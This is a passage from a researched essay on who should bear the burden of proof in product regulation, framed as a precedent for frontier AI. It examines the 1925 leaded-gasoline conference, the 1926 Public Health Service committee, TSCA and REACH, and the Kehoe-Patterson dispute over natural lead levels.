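# Who must prove what: leaded gasoline, CFCs and asbestos as precedents for regulating frontier AI

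## What a burden of proof is, and the three products in brief

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence that settles a disputed question. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive, so disputes about suspect products are often about who should carry it. The makers of leaded gasoline, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and asbestos argued for decades that their products should stay on sale until someone proved them harmful. Governments eventually restricted all three, CFCs within a few years of the first warning and the other two after more than a generation. Legislators now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can require developers to show that a system is safe, or leave it to others to show that it is dangerous.

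### In court and in regulation

In a civil suit the person who brings the claim normally has to prove it, and in a criminal trial the prosecution has to. Lawyers divide this burden into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases with such ties. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease, and the widow of Michael Santoro, a harbor worker, had claimed benefits after his death. In each case the Labor Department's judge found both sides' evidence equally convincing and awarded the benefits, because department policy gave claimants the benefit of a true doubt. The Court rejected the policy. The Administrative Procedure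 Act of 1946 places the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. The justices took this to mean the burden of persuasion, so the claimant loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

An agency that wants to ban a chemical is likewise the party asking for something, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the chemical stays on sale. If a company needs a licence to sell its product, the company is the one asking, and the same evidence keeps the product off the market. A legislature therefore assigns the burden of proof largely by deciding who has to ask. In regulation, the work of gathering evidence and the risk of losing without it usually fall on the same party, and people call both the "burden of proof".

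### Five questions inside one phrase

Arguments about the burden of proof tend to mix five questions: who must bring the evidence, how strong it must be, who pays for it and holds it, what a company may do until there is an answer, and who bears the loss if that answer comes late. A law can be strict on one of these and lax on another, so deciding who carries the burden leaves much unsettled.

When people talk about the burden of proof, they usually mean who must provide the evidence. *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares two laws that put this burden on opposite sides. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed a risk before controlling it. Under REACH, the European Union chemicals law that took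 effect in 2007, companies generally have to show that their chemicals do no harm or can be handled safely.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and it varies widely. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter by David Gee, ranks standards on a rough scale of probability. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the test in most criminal courts, corresponds to 90 to 99 percent. The "balance of probabilities" used in civil courts is in a middle band, and scientific suspicion of risk is at 10 to 33 percent. Gee's percentages are illustrative, since few statutes contain a number. He takes his main argument from Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who helped link smoking to lung cancer. Hill argued in 1965 that the standard should depend on the consequences of a mistake. He would restrict a morning-sickness drug on slight evidence and replace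 a suspect workplace oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked.

Confusion over the standard of proof can lead to conflicting reports of the same finding. A 13-country study of mobile phones and brain cancer found suggestions of a raised risk among the heaviest users, but biases in the study ruled out a causal conclusion. The BBC reported that there was no proof of a risk, while the *Telegraph* reported on the same day that half an hour of use a day increased the risk.

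The third question, who pays for the evidence and who holds it, deserves more attention than it gets. Under TSCA, the EPA carried the burden of proof while companies held most of the means of meeting it. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that companies brought about 700 new chemicals to market each year, and that 85 percent of the notices they sent to the EPA contained no health or safety test data. The law did not require them to test. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a bad result could only hurt the product. For a chemical already on sale, the EPA could order tests only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment were exposed to substantial quantities of it. The agency then had to write a rule,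 which took two to ten years. By 2009 it had ordered tests for about 200 of the roughly 80,000 chemicals in use. Outsiders could do little to fill the gap, since about 95 percent of the notices on new chemicals contained information that the company claimed was confidential.

Rules also differ in what they allow before the question of safety is settled. When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, some 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and they stayed there while the agency decided which ones to examine. World Trade Organization rules, by contrast, let a country provisionally restrict an import based on the information it has while it looks for better evidence.

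Who bears the loss depends on which mistake the regulator makes. A regulatory false negative is a failure to restrict something that later proves harmful. The people exposed to it bear most of the damage, and as Gee points out, the company pays only where victims win compensation. A regulatory false positive is a restriction on something that later proves not to carry the suspected risk, which costs the company sales and leaves its customers without a useful product. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes Gee's chapter, counts leaded gasoline among the false negatives.

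### Two rules that have long existed side by side

Under a proof-of-harm rule, a company may sell a product until someone shows that it is harmful. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the leaded-gasoline industry, gave this rule its best-known form at a government conference in 1925. Historians call his version the Kehoe rule or the "show me the data" paradigm. Under a proof-of-safety rule, a company may not sell a product, or may not sell it widely, until the company shows that the product is acceptably safe.

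Both rules are long established. The United States has applied a proof-of-safety rule to medicines since 1938, when Congress reacted to the deaths of about a hundred people who had taken an untested liquid antibiotic. Companies then had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. At first, a company could start selling if the agency did not object within a waiting period. Since 1962 the agency has had to approve each new drug, and the maker has also had to show that the drug works. Leaded gasoline was sold in the United States throughout those years under the opposite rule.

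By contrast, TSCA let companies sell nearly all industrial chemicals without first proving them safe, leaving medicines and pesticides to other laws. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical, and could then proceed unless the agency intervened. To restrict a chemical already on the market, the EPA had to find an unreasonable risk, and Stephenson counted only five chemicals restricted on that ground between 1976 and 2009. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA must make an affirmative finding on each new chemical before it reaches the market, which is much closer to how drugs are treated. The agency must still find a risk before restricting an existing chemical.

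A proof-of-safety rule can allow some risk. Regulators approve toxic cancer drugs because the disease is worse. Similarly, under REACH, a company that cannot show that it adequately controls the risks of a chemical of very high concern may still get permission to use it if the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

### The precautionary principle

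The precautionary principle falls between these two rules. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference. Under this form, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This does not shift the burden of proof, so a regulator who accepts it may still have to show that the threat is real enough to act on.

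The strong form of the precautionary principle makes action a duty, or moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants to introduce the risk. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 took the second approach, writing that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden. Ministers from the countries around the North Sea had earlier called for action against potentially damaging substances even without scientific evidence "to prove a causal link". Opponents of the principle often cite that sentence as permission to ban things without any evidence. Gee replies that the ministers dropped the need for proof of causation, not the need for evidence, and he seems to be right about the wording. He also argues that every responsible use of the principle needs some plausible evidence of harm, and he thinks the amount needed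 varies from case to case. That is reasonable but gives a regulator little guidance.

Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, a regulator needed only a scientific suspicion of risk to act against a substance. The manufacturer then had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the substance was safe. This put a much heavier burden on the manufacturer than on the regulator. Few products would pass the manufacturer's test, so which products the law could restrict depended largely on what counted as a suspicion.

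### The three products

Leaded gasoline contained a small amount of tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking and so let carmakers build more powerful ones. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect in 1921. In 1924, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, much of which DuPont made. Car exhaust spread the lead through air, dust and soil. Lead damages the nervous system, especially in young children, lowers their intelligence, and raises blood pressure in adults. A chemist at the US Public Health Service warned of the danger in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. Some cities and states temporarily banned it in the mid-1920s, but the EPA didn't order the first national cuts in its lead content until 1973. US law has prohibited it for road vehicles since 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for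 cars, stopped in 2021.

CFCs came out of the same company, where Thomas Midgley, who had found the anti-knock effect of tetraethyl lead, developed them with colleagues at the end of the 1920s as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. DuPont sold them under the name Freon, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and to blow foam. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the warning in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a year before DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Production for most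 uses ended in industrial countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat. Companies such as Johns-Manville in the United States and Turner & Newall in Britain made them into insulation, roofing, cement pipes and brake linings. People who breathe in the fibers may fall ill decades later. The EPA has found that chrysotile, or white asbestos, can cause asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen) and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. British factory inspectors reported the harm in 1898, and Britain imposed dust controls in 1931. The EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down most of that ban in 1991. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form still used in or imported into the country, according to Field's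 *5th Circ. Denies EPA Asbestos Rule Challenges Over Standing* (2026). On November 19, 2026, the same appeals court dismissed every challenge to the new ban. Judge Engelhardt held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of the challengers had standing to sue, so the court never considered whether the ban was lawful. The EPA plans to propose a separate rule in February 2027 on asbestos already in buildings, according to the National Law Review's *EPA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (2026).

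The gap between warning and restriction was 51 years for leaded gasoline, 33 for asbestos and four for CFCs. These figures depend on what counts as a warning. Gee treats the asbestos risk as known only from 1930, and mesothelioma before 1959 and ozone loss before 1974 as things nobody had thought to look for.

| Product | First warning | First national restriction | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1973 (US limits on lead content) | 1996 (US road vehicles); 2021 (last country to sell it for cars) |
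| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (most US spray cans) | 1996 (production, industrial countries); 2010 (production, developing countries) |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931 (British dust controls) | 1989 (US, mostly struck down in 1991); 2005 (European Union); 2024 (US, chrysotile) |

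## How the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline put the burden on the critics

Leaded gasoline went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on February 1, 1923, and the first people it killed were the workers who made and blended the additive, tetraethyl lead. In pure form, it passes through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the verbatim record of a meeting where the industry and its critics argued over the fuel, includes a medical description of the victims. They stopped sleeping, staggered, talked without pause and saw people who were not there. Two of the dead had worked with the additive for only five weeks.

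Nobody kept an official count of the workers killed or poisoned. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane. *Ethyl lead gas history* lists seven deaths there, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton. Speakers at the 1925 meeting put total deaths at between 11 and 15. Grace Burnham, director of the Workers' Health Bureau, counted 149 poisonings from the companies' own statements at the meeting.

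At first, filling stations also handled the concentrated additive, mixing it into gasoline from one-ounce bottles or with small hand pumps. A man in West Virginia wrote that he had filled thousands of the bottles, with the fluid up to his elbows, before he knew of any danger. After Bayway, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation withdrew about 17,000 hand pumps and moved the mixing to bulk depots, so station workers handled only gasoline with about one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300. New York City banned leaded gasoline anyway, while New York State banned only the concentrate. On May 5, 1925, after about 300 million gallons had been sold, Ethyl's board suspended sales.

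### A conference that could not ban anything

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the Public Health Service, called the conference for May 20, 1925. He opened it by telling the guests that it was "in no sense a legal hearing". No federal law let his agency stop shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful, because that power belonged to the states and cities. He did not expect them to need it, since he had assurances that the companies would act if the fuel was found to be harmful. The agency had also lacked the money to study the fuel, so the Bureau of Mines had studied it in cooperation with Ethyl. The government could not pay the guests' train fares, and the conference ended at 5:45 that afternoon.

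Yandell Henderson, a professor of applied physiology at Yale and an authority on poisonous gases, thought this gap in the law mattered far more than the fuel. If gasoline were a food, he said, a federal bureau would already have full authority over it. He wanted Congress to give some agency at least the power to investigate other substances and advise on them. Ethyl did not need a licence to sell leaded gasoline. Anyone who wanted it banned had to ask each city and state separately and provide the evidence.

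The evidence that day came mostly from the companies or from research they had helped to arrange. Over about eight months the Bureau of Mines had exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons 188 times to diluted exhaust from an engine burning leaded gasoline, and found no stored lead in them. With five times as much additive in the fuel, some animals of every species stored lead, and after six months the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5 percent lead. Critics focused on the dust. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's public health school, pointed out that the lead in the exhaust was ordinary lead, and that physicians had studied the effects of breathing lead dust for a century.

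Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who had looked after the workers at the Dayton plant since June 1924, presented a study of people who had handled the diluted fuel. He had examined 30 men, most with at least two years' exposure, and found no sign of lead poisoning. But his laboratory had found about as much lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said the fuel had never been sold, as in those of the exposed men. His animal experiment had failed too, because he had housed the control animals in a room where returned cans of the additive were stored, and they had absorbed lead. Kehoe admitted these problems to the conference and said he did not regard his data on the men as conclusive. Edsall thought the work on the men had to be set aside because of some technical error. Under a rule that requires proof of harm, though, setting a study aside helps the seller, because a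 failed experiment does not prove harm.

### Kehoe's promise and the opposite proposal

After Henderson attacked the industry's evidence, Kehoe replied that the company cared more about facts than opinions. He promised that it would stop distributing the gasoline "from that moment" if anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists" from handling it or from its exhaust, or that it was a danger to the public. But he said a material so important for saving fuel could not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions".

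These sentences are the Kehoe rule. They contain a real commitment, but they also favor the seller in three ways. Someone has to show the hazard, and Kehoe did not offer to do it. The hazard must be actual, not just probable. And the fuel stays on sale in the meantime, although Ethyl had stopped selling it in May 1925.

Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey, speaking for Ethyl and its owners, argued that abandoning the additive out of fear would be an unheard-of blunder, and that only "proof of the facts" should stop its use. He called it an "apparent gift of God", the result of ten years of research at General Motors, and said that three cubic centimeters might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further. The argument carried weight because the President had just appointed a committee on conserving petroleum. Burnham replied that the additive had been no gift of God to the 11 men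 it had killed.

Several physicians argued instead that leaded gasoline should be kept off the market until it was proved safe. M. de M. Touart, whose New York hospital had treated men from Bayway, said the fuel was under suspicion, so companies should withhold it from the public "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting tetraethyl lead in all American gasoline would spread about 50,000 tons of lead a year over the country. He wasn't sure that this would poison anyone, but he thought that spreading lead on that scale required proof of safety first. Haven Emerson of Columbia wanted the same rule for every suspect new chemical, with its harmlessness shown "beyond doubt".

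Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, doubted that people would handle leaded gasoline safely. She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even with a conscientious employer and medical supervision. She said a factory could control its workers, but asked who would control every garage in the country. Lead poisoning built up slowly and rarely produced striking symptoms, so safe use would take "eternal vigilance", which she did not expect from Americans.

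The defenders of leaded gasoline included public health officials. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, had interviewed 170 people who had handled the fluid or the fuel for 11 months on average. Only nine had been ill, and none of the illnesses seemed to come from the gasoline. He said he could not justify a ban with those results. Ohio's health department had written to 13 cities, and none of the 11 that replied reported any ill health. Henderson answered that not one good practicing physician in a thousand would recognize mild poisoning from inhaled lead. He cited Danbury, Connecticut, where ordinary doctors had failed to diagnose mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water. If he was right, the lack of reported illness in Ohio was weak evidence that leaded gasoline was safe.

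The argument ended in a dispute over whether the conference should call for a halt to distribution. Emerson and Matthias Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, proposed that a committee of experts report by January 1, 1926, and that distribution stop until then. Francis Patterson, an industrial physician from Pennsylvania, wanted the call for a halt removed. He asked where the clinical data would come from if nobody sold the fuel. Henderson replied that a considerable number of garages could use it in a large experiment while the general public went without. E. W. Webb of Ethyl complained of an "implied threat" to a company that had stopped voluntarily. Howard said he was inclined to agree about stopping but objected "most strenuously" to the conference's asking for it. In its final resolution, the conference only endorsed as wise Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily. Burnham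 got the conference to add that public funds alone should pay for the study.

For the next eight months, the manufacturers followed something close to a proof-of-safety rule, waiting for the experts before they resumed sales. But they did so voluntarily, and Ethyl had avoided any statement by a public body that a suspect fuel should stay off the market until someone cleared it.

### What the committee of 1926 found

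Cumming appointed seven experts, including Edsall, and the agency's own doctors did the fieldwork in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some firms still had leaded gasoline. William Mansfield Clark, the chemist who had warned of the danger in 1922, led the chemical analyses. The U.S. Public Health Service's committee report (1926) describes a careful design for its day. One physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and the people who examined him or tested his samples did not know which group he belonged to. The study also included men from two factories with a known lead-dust problem, to check that its methods could detect lead absorption.

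The doctors measured lead in the men's feces and looked for stippling, the dark specks that appear in red blood cells after a person absorbs lead. These figures add up the committee's tables:

| Group | Men | More than 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash | Definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary gasoline | 36 | 35% | 12% |
| Drivers, leaded gasoline | 77 | 34% | 12% |
| Garage and station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | 47% | 24% |
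| Garage and station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | 71% | 46% |
| Workers in lead-dust factories | 61 | 98% | 93% |

The drivers showed no difference, but the garage workers did. Although 21 men make a small comparison group, the committee thought leaded gasoline was the probable cause, because the men with more exposure to it excreted more lead. None of the garage workers had recognizable symptoms. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, as long as proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

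The study was too small to rule out a low rate of poisoning. The two groups that used leaded gasoline had 134 men between them. If a share *p* of such men develop poisoning within two years, the chance of finding no case among 134 is (1 − *p*) to the power of 134, which falls to 5 percent only when *p* reaches about 2.2 percent. So the result was compatible with poisoning in up to about one man in 45, even if the doctors would have caught every case. Burnham had estimated that about 767,000 people worked in jobs that would bring them into contact with the fuel or its exhaust, and 2.2 percent of them is about 17,000. That is an upper limit, and the true number may have been close to zero. The study also covered only adult men, most with about two years' exposure, so it could not have detected the damage to young children's intelligence that researchers established much later.

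The committee members knew most of this. They wrote that they had studied few people for a comparatively short time, and that wider use might create conditions very different from those in Dayton. "Longer experience" might show that even the slight storage of lead they had found caused poisoning in susceptible people, or less obvious chronic disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress to continue it.

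### How "no good grounds" became "safe"

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) records that a second conference unanimously adopted the committee's report on January 19, 1926. Hamilton and Burnham attended, but Henderson is not on the attendance list. The agency drafted regulations that states could choose to adopt, and sales resumed. Within a few years, nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

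The committee concluded that there were no grounds for a ban at the time and that investigation had to continue. The first conclusion has been repeated much more than the second. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a modern teaching page, describes a Public Health Service "decision to allow" the additive back on the market and a committee that saw no good reason to continue its prohibition. But the federal government had never prohibited leaded gasoline, and the Public Health Service had no power to allow it. A Bureau of Mines statement had been misread in a similar way. Interior Secretary Hubert Work, whose department ran the bureau, told the 1925 conference that people had accepted the statement as final when it was only a progress report.

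LibreTexts also reports that nobody acted on the call for further independent study. Research continued, but with a different sponsor. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, explains that Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati had studied the fuel since 1924 and had sent reports to Ethyl in 1925, 1927 and 1928. In 1959 the Surgeon General had to consider whether makers could raise the limit on tetraethyl lead from three to four cubic centimeters a gallon. The U.S. Public Health Service (1959) records that a new committee prepared for its meeting by reading the bulletins of 1925 and 1926, which included the study of 252 men that its own sponsors had called too small and too short.

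### Why both outcomes suited Ethyl

The historian Alan Loeb argued that the Kehoe rule favored Ethyl whether or not leaded gasoline was harmful. Even if it was, the company would go on selling it until somebody proved the harm, which might take decades.

Loeb's argument depends on how long proof takes, and harm from lead was slow to prove. The poison builds up over years. Its mild effects, such as anemia, stomach trouble and tiredness, look like many other illnesses, and Edsall warned the conference that doctors would overlook them. The agency that wanted to study the fuel had to ask Congress for money, while the company could finance research from sales. The spread of the fuel also made comparisons harder, because a study needs people who have not absorbed lead. Investigators could find hardly any even in 1925. Ten workers at the government's laboratory, with no known exposure, all had lead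 in their feces. The committee treated such amounts as roughly normal, an assumption that the geochemist Clair Patterson attacked 40 years later.

Kehoe's promise had some credibility because Ethyl had just stopped selling its only product before anyone had shown that a motorist had been hurt, which was more than his rule required. But no one could enforce the promise, and Ethyl's own people would judge whether a hazard was "actual". Ethyl also resumed sales after the first report in its favor, before the open questions had been answered.

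Treating the danger to factory workers separately from the danger to the public also helped the company. DuPont's manager, W. F. Harrington, acknowledged the deaths in his plants, blamed inexperience and faulty design, and said the company had corrected the problem. Thomas Midgley, by then an Ethyl vice president, stressed careful discipline of the men. Howard described Bayway as a manufacturing hazard that was "not a point of discussion here". The 1926 committee agreed that the accidents "threw no direct light" on the question of retail sale. All the known deaths were therefore attributed to a problem the companies said they had solved, and none counted as evidence of a risk to the public.

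There was a sound reason to distinguish full-strength tetraethyl lead from leaded gasoline. According to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Henderson at first believed that the public would be exposed to the full-strength additive, and warned that a car in trouble on Fifth Avenue could drive passersby mad. The additive couldn't do that once it was diluted a thousandfold and burned. But it still left lead behind, and Edsall's point about a century of experience with lead dust was a better guide to that danger. By treating leaded gasoline as a new product with a clean record on the street, the industry discarded most of what physicians already knew about lead. DuPont's success in cleaning up a factory didn't address Hamilton's worry either, since garage owners had no medical departments.

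The form of the question mattered at least as much. The committee considered whether there were good grounds to prohibit the fuel and concluded that there were not. If it had been asked whether there were good grounds to permit the fuel everywhere, the same tables would have been awkward for Ethyl, because they showed more lead in the bodies of men who handled the fuel.

### The objection that nobody can prove a negative

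The industry's best argument against the physicians' alternative is that it requires impossible proof. Jerome Cole, who spoke for the lead industry, said in 1975 that no one can ever prove absolutely that a substance is safe. However many people researchers examine, the next one might fall ill, or the harm might take another ten years to appear. A rule that requires such proof would ban everything, however beneficial.

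This is logically right, and the arithmetic of the 1926 study illustrates it. With 1,340 healthy men instead of 134, the highest poisoning rate compatible with the result would have fallen to about 0.2 percent, but no number of healthy men would have brought it to zero. The argument also works against what some of the critics said. Touart wanted safety shown conclusively, Burnham used the same word, and Emerson said "beyond doubt". No fuel, including plain gasoline, could have met those standards if they were taken literally.

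The argument that safety can never be proved absolutely doesn't work against a sensible proof-of-safety rule, which asks only for acceptable safety. A maker can show that or fail to show it, and American drug companies have sold new medicines under such a rule since 1938. Proof of harm is never absolute either. Kehoe did not ask for harm to be proved beyond all doubt before sales stopped, so he assumed that people could agree on how much evidence was reasonable. If they can do that for harm, it is hard to see why they couldn't do it for safety.

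In 1925, Ethyl could have faced a modest test of whether people who worked with leaded gasoline absorbed more lead than people doing the same work with ordinary gasoline. This would not have required anyone to prove a negative. The committee ran almost exactly this test, and garage workers who handled leaded gasoline probably did absorb more. One can argue, as the committee tentatively did, that the extra lead was too little to matter, but that is a dispute about how much risk to accept, and it doesn't depend on whether absolute proof is possible.

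Cole's argument is strongest where harm is slow and spread thinly over millions of people. With harm like that, even a reasonable demonstration of safety might have taken ten or twenty years, and the country would have gone without the fuel savings meanwhile. The size of that loss depends on what else could have stopped engines from knocking.

### The alternatives, and what the critics lacked

Charles Kettering, who led research at General Motors and was president of Ethyl, told the conference that other substances also prevented knock. His team had got high compression without knock from alcohols and from benzol, a coal-derived liquid that is mostly benzene, and they judged other additives against a blend with 40 percent benzol. Iodine did the same job at about 3 percent and aniline at 2 percent, but he said neither was available in sufficient quantity. Tetraethyl lead needed less than a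 tenth of 1 percent, which made it very cheap to ship and mix. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, concludes that General Motors chose it over other viable alternatives.

Ethanol was the most obvious of these. It was already in commercial use in France, where a 1923 law obliged gasoline importers to buy alcohol for blending. But gasoline needed far more ethanol than lead, and producing it meant growing and distilling crops. Benzol blends were already sold in the United States, and Howard said that they had made up 70 percent of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923. He mentioned this to embarrass the critics, since benzol is also a cumulative poison and had killed many of the Bureau of Mines' guinea pigs. Asked whether Baltimore had seen any chronic benzol poisoning, the city health department's representative replied that it had not investigated.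 Howard's point was fair, because the critics were asking for proof of safety for one risky fuel and not for another, but it applies much less to ethanol.

Hamilton responded by asking chemists to find a substitute. During the First World War, she recalled, British aircraft workers had died from tetrachlorethane, a solvent used to coat fighter planes. After 12 deaths, and during a desperate shortage of planes, British chemists found a replacement and the government stopped using the solvent. Looking for a substitute avoids much of the difficulty of proof, because a regulator comparing two ways of doing the same job needs to know only which is probably worse, and doesn't have to prove either one safe. The conference took no vote on her proposal, and the committee's task covered only the hazards of leaded gasoline.

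Nobody at the conference could name a driver, a pedestrian or a filling-station worker whom the diluted fuel had poisoned. The critics' best figure was Henderson's calculation that a person spending ten hours a day on a busy New York street would inhale half a milligram of lead, and a garage worker two and a half. One milligram a day was thought almost certain to cause poisoning eventually. But Henderson assumed that all the lead left the exhaust and stayed in the air, and said the figure would be lower if some of it stuck in the muffler. The Bureau of Mines had measured only about 28 percent of the possible lead in suspension. At that rate, the street dose falls to about 0.14 milligrams and the garage dose to 0.7, both below one milligram. Edsall was sure there was a hazard but said he could not tell how severe it was, and that only long and very careful studies would show it.

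## Who did the research and who saw the results

The committee of 1926 had hoped Congress would fund the long and careful studies that Edsall wanted, but the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice instead. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, recounts Kehoe's argument that the industry should continue the work at its own expense, since there was no sign of immediate danger. Ethyl had promised to stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone showed an actual hazard, and it was now paying for most of the research that might find one.

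Asbestos and CFC makers also paid for research on their own products, though on different terms, and the terms mattered.

### The laboratory in Cincinnati

Companies had tried to control the evidence before 1926. General Motors paid for the Bureau of Mines' animal experiments, and the bureau had to send its drafts to Ethyl for "comments, criticism and approval", according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. Henderson refused to join a study that General Motors was paying for, and soon lost his contracts with the bureau and with Standard Oil. Around the same time, an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* declared the fuel completely safe. Its writer, Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department, was a paid consultant to Ethyl.

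After 1926 the research moved to the Kettering Laboratory, which Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors founded at the University of Cincinnati with a gift of $130,000. Kehoe directed it while also serving as Ethyl's medical director. The industry equipped the building, financed most of the research and paid Kehoe's salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He once boasted to the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject", which was close to true.

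Kehoe's defense of leaded gasoline rested on three claims, one of which was that lead is a natural part of the human body. He first inferred this from Dayton workers who did not handle the additive but still excreted lead. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated plant, he tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. The villagers cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe knew this but thought the old glaze released very little lead.

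He also claimed that the body reaches a balance. Volunteers in his laboratory ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, some for years, and he found that in most cases they eventually excreted about as much as they took in. This was useful work, and it is still true that an adult on a steady intake does not store lead without limit. But a person can be in balance with a lot of lead in the body or a little, so the finding did not show whether the amount was harmless.

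The third claim was that lead does no harm below a threshold. Kehoe put the threshold at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, and he told the Senate in 1966 that even infants had not been found poisoned below that level. He estimated a safe level in air of about 100 micrograms per cubic meter. The average American had about 25 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and city air contained about one microgram per cubic meter, so by his estimates there seemed to be no reason to worry.

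### How Patterson estimated natural lead

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across lead pollution while working out the age of the earth, which he put at 4.55 billion years in 1956. His method used the lead in a meteorite, so he had to keep other lead out of his samples, and he found it in the air, the water and his own hair. In 1965 he published a paper arguing that the lead Kehoe called normal came mostly from industry.

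Nobody in 1965 had measured the lead in an uncontaminated human body, so Patterson estimated it from the chemistry of related metals. Plants absorb calcium from soil more readily than they absorb heavy metals, and animals do the same when they eat the plants. Barium is a heavy metal that industry had not spread around the world, so Patterson used its decline relative to calcium along the food chain to estimate roughly how lead would have behaved. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Patterson estimated in *Lead Pollution* that the ratio was probably 12,000 in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 in uncontaminated mammals. An adult body contains about a kilogram of calcium, so at that ratio it would contain about two milligrams of lead, compared with about 200 milligrams in the average American at the time.

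Patterson checked the two milligrams against the amounts in the body of lead's neighbors in the periodic table, such as tin and mercury. He also estimated how much lead people absorbed each day, shown here with figures from Caltech's *Lead*, a 1965 magazine article on his work:

| Source | Natural (micrograms absorbed per day) | Typical American, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
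| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco (a pack and a half a day) | none | 10 |

A city dweller who did not smoke therefore absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. The table also shows why Kehoe could treat air as a minor source. He counted the lead people took in, which was about a third of a milligram a day from food and drink and as little as a twentieth of that from breathing. But the gut absorbs only about 5 percent of the lead people swallow, while the lungs absorb about 40 percent of what they inhale. At those rates, Kehoe's own intake figures imply that air supplied more than a quarter of the lead reaching the blood, rather than 5 percent.

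This was still an inference, and Kehoe attacked it as one. He complained that Patterson had left out metals that didn't fit the pattern, such as magnesium and aluminum. The evidence for contamination of the environment was more direct. Patterson and a colleague collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen, in northern California. Its lead isotopes, which differ from one ore deposit to another, matched those in Los Angeles air, 500 miles to the south, and in San Diego gasoline, as a later Caltech account explains. They did not match those in prehistoric sediments off the coast. In the snow of northern Greenland, lead tripled in the two decades after 1940. Estimates of how far lead in human bodies had risen above its natural level still vary. Patterson put it at about 100 times that level in 1965, and Needleman and Gee put it at some 600.

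### Why "typical" was mistaken for "natural"

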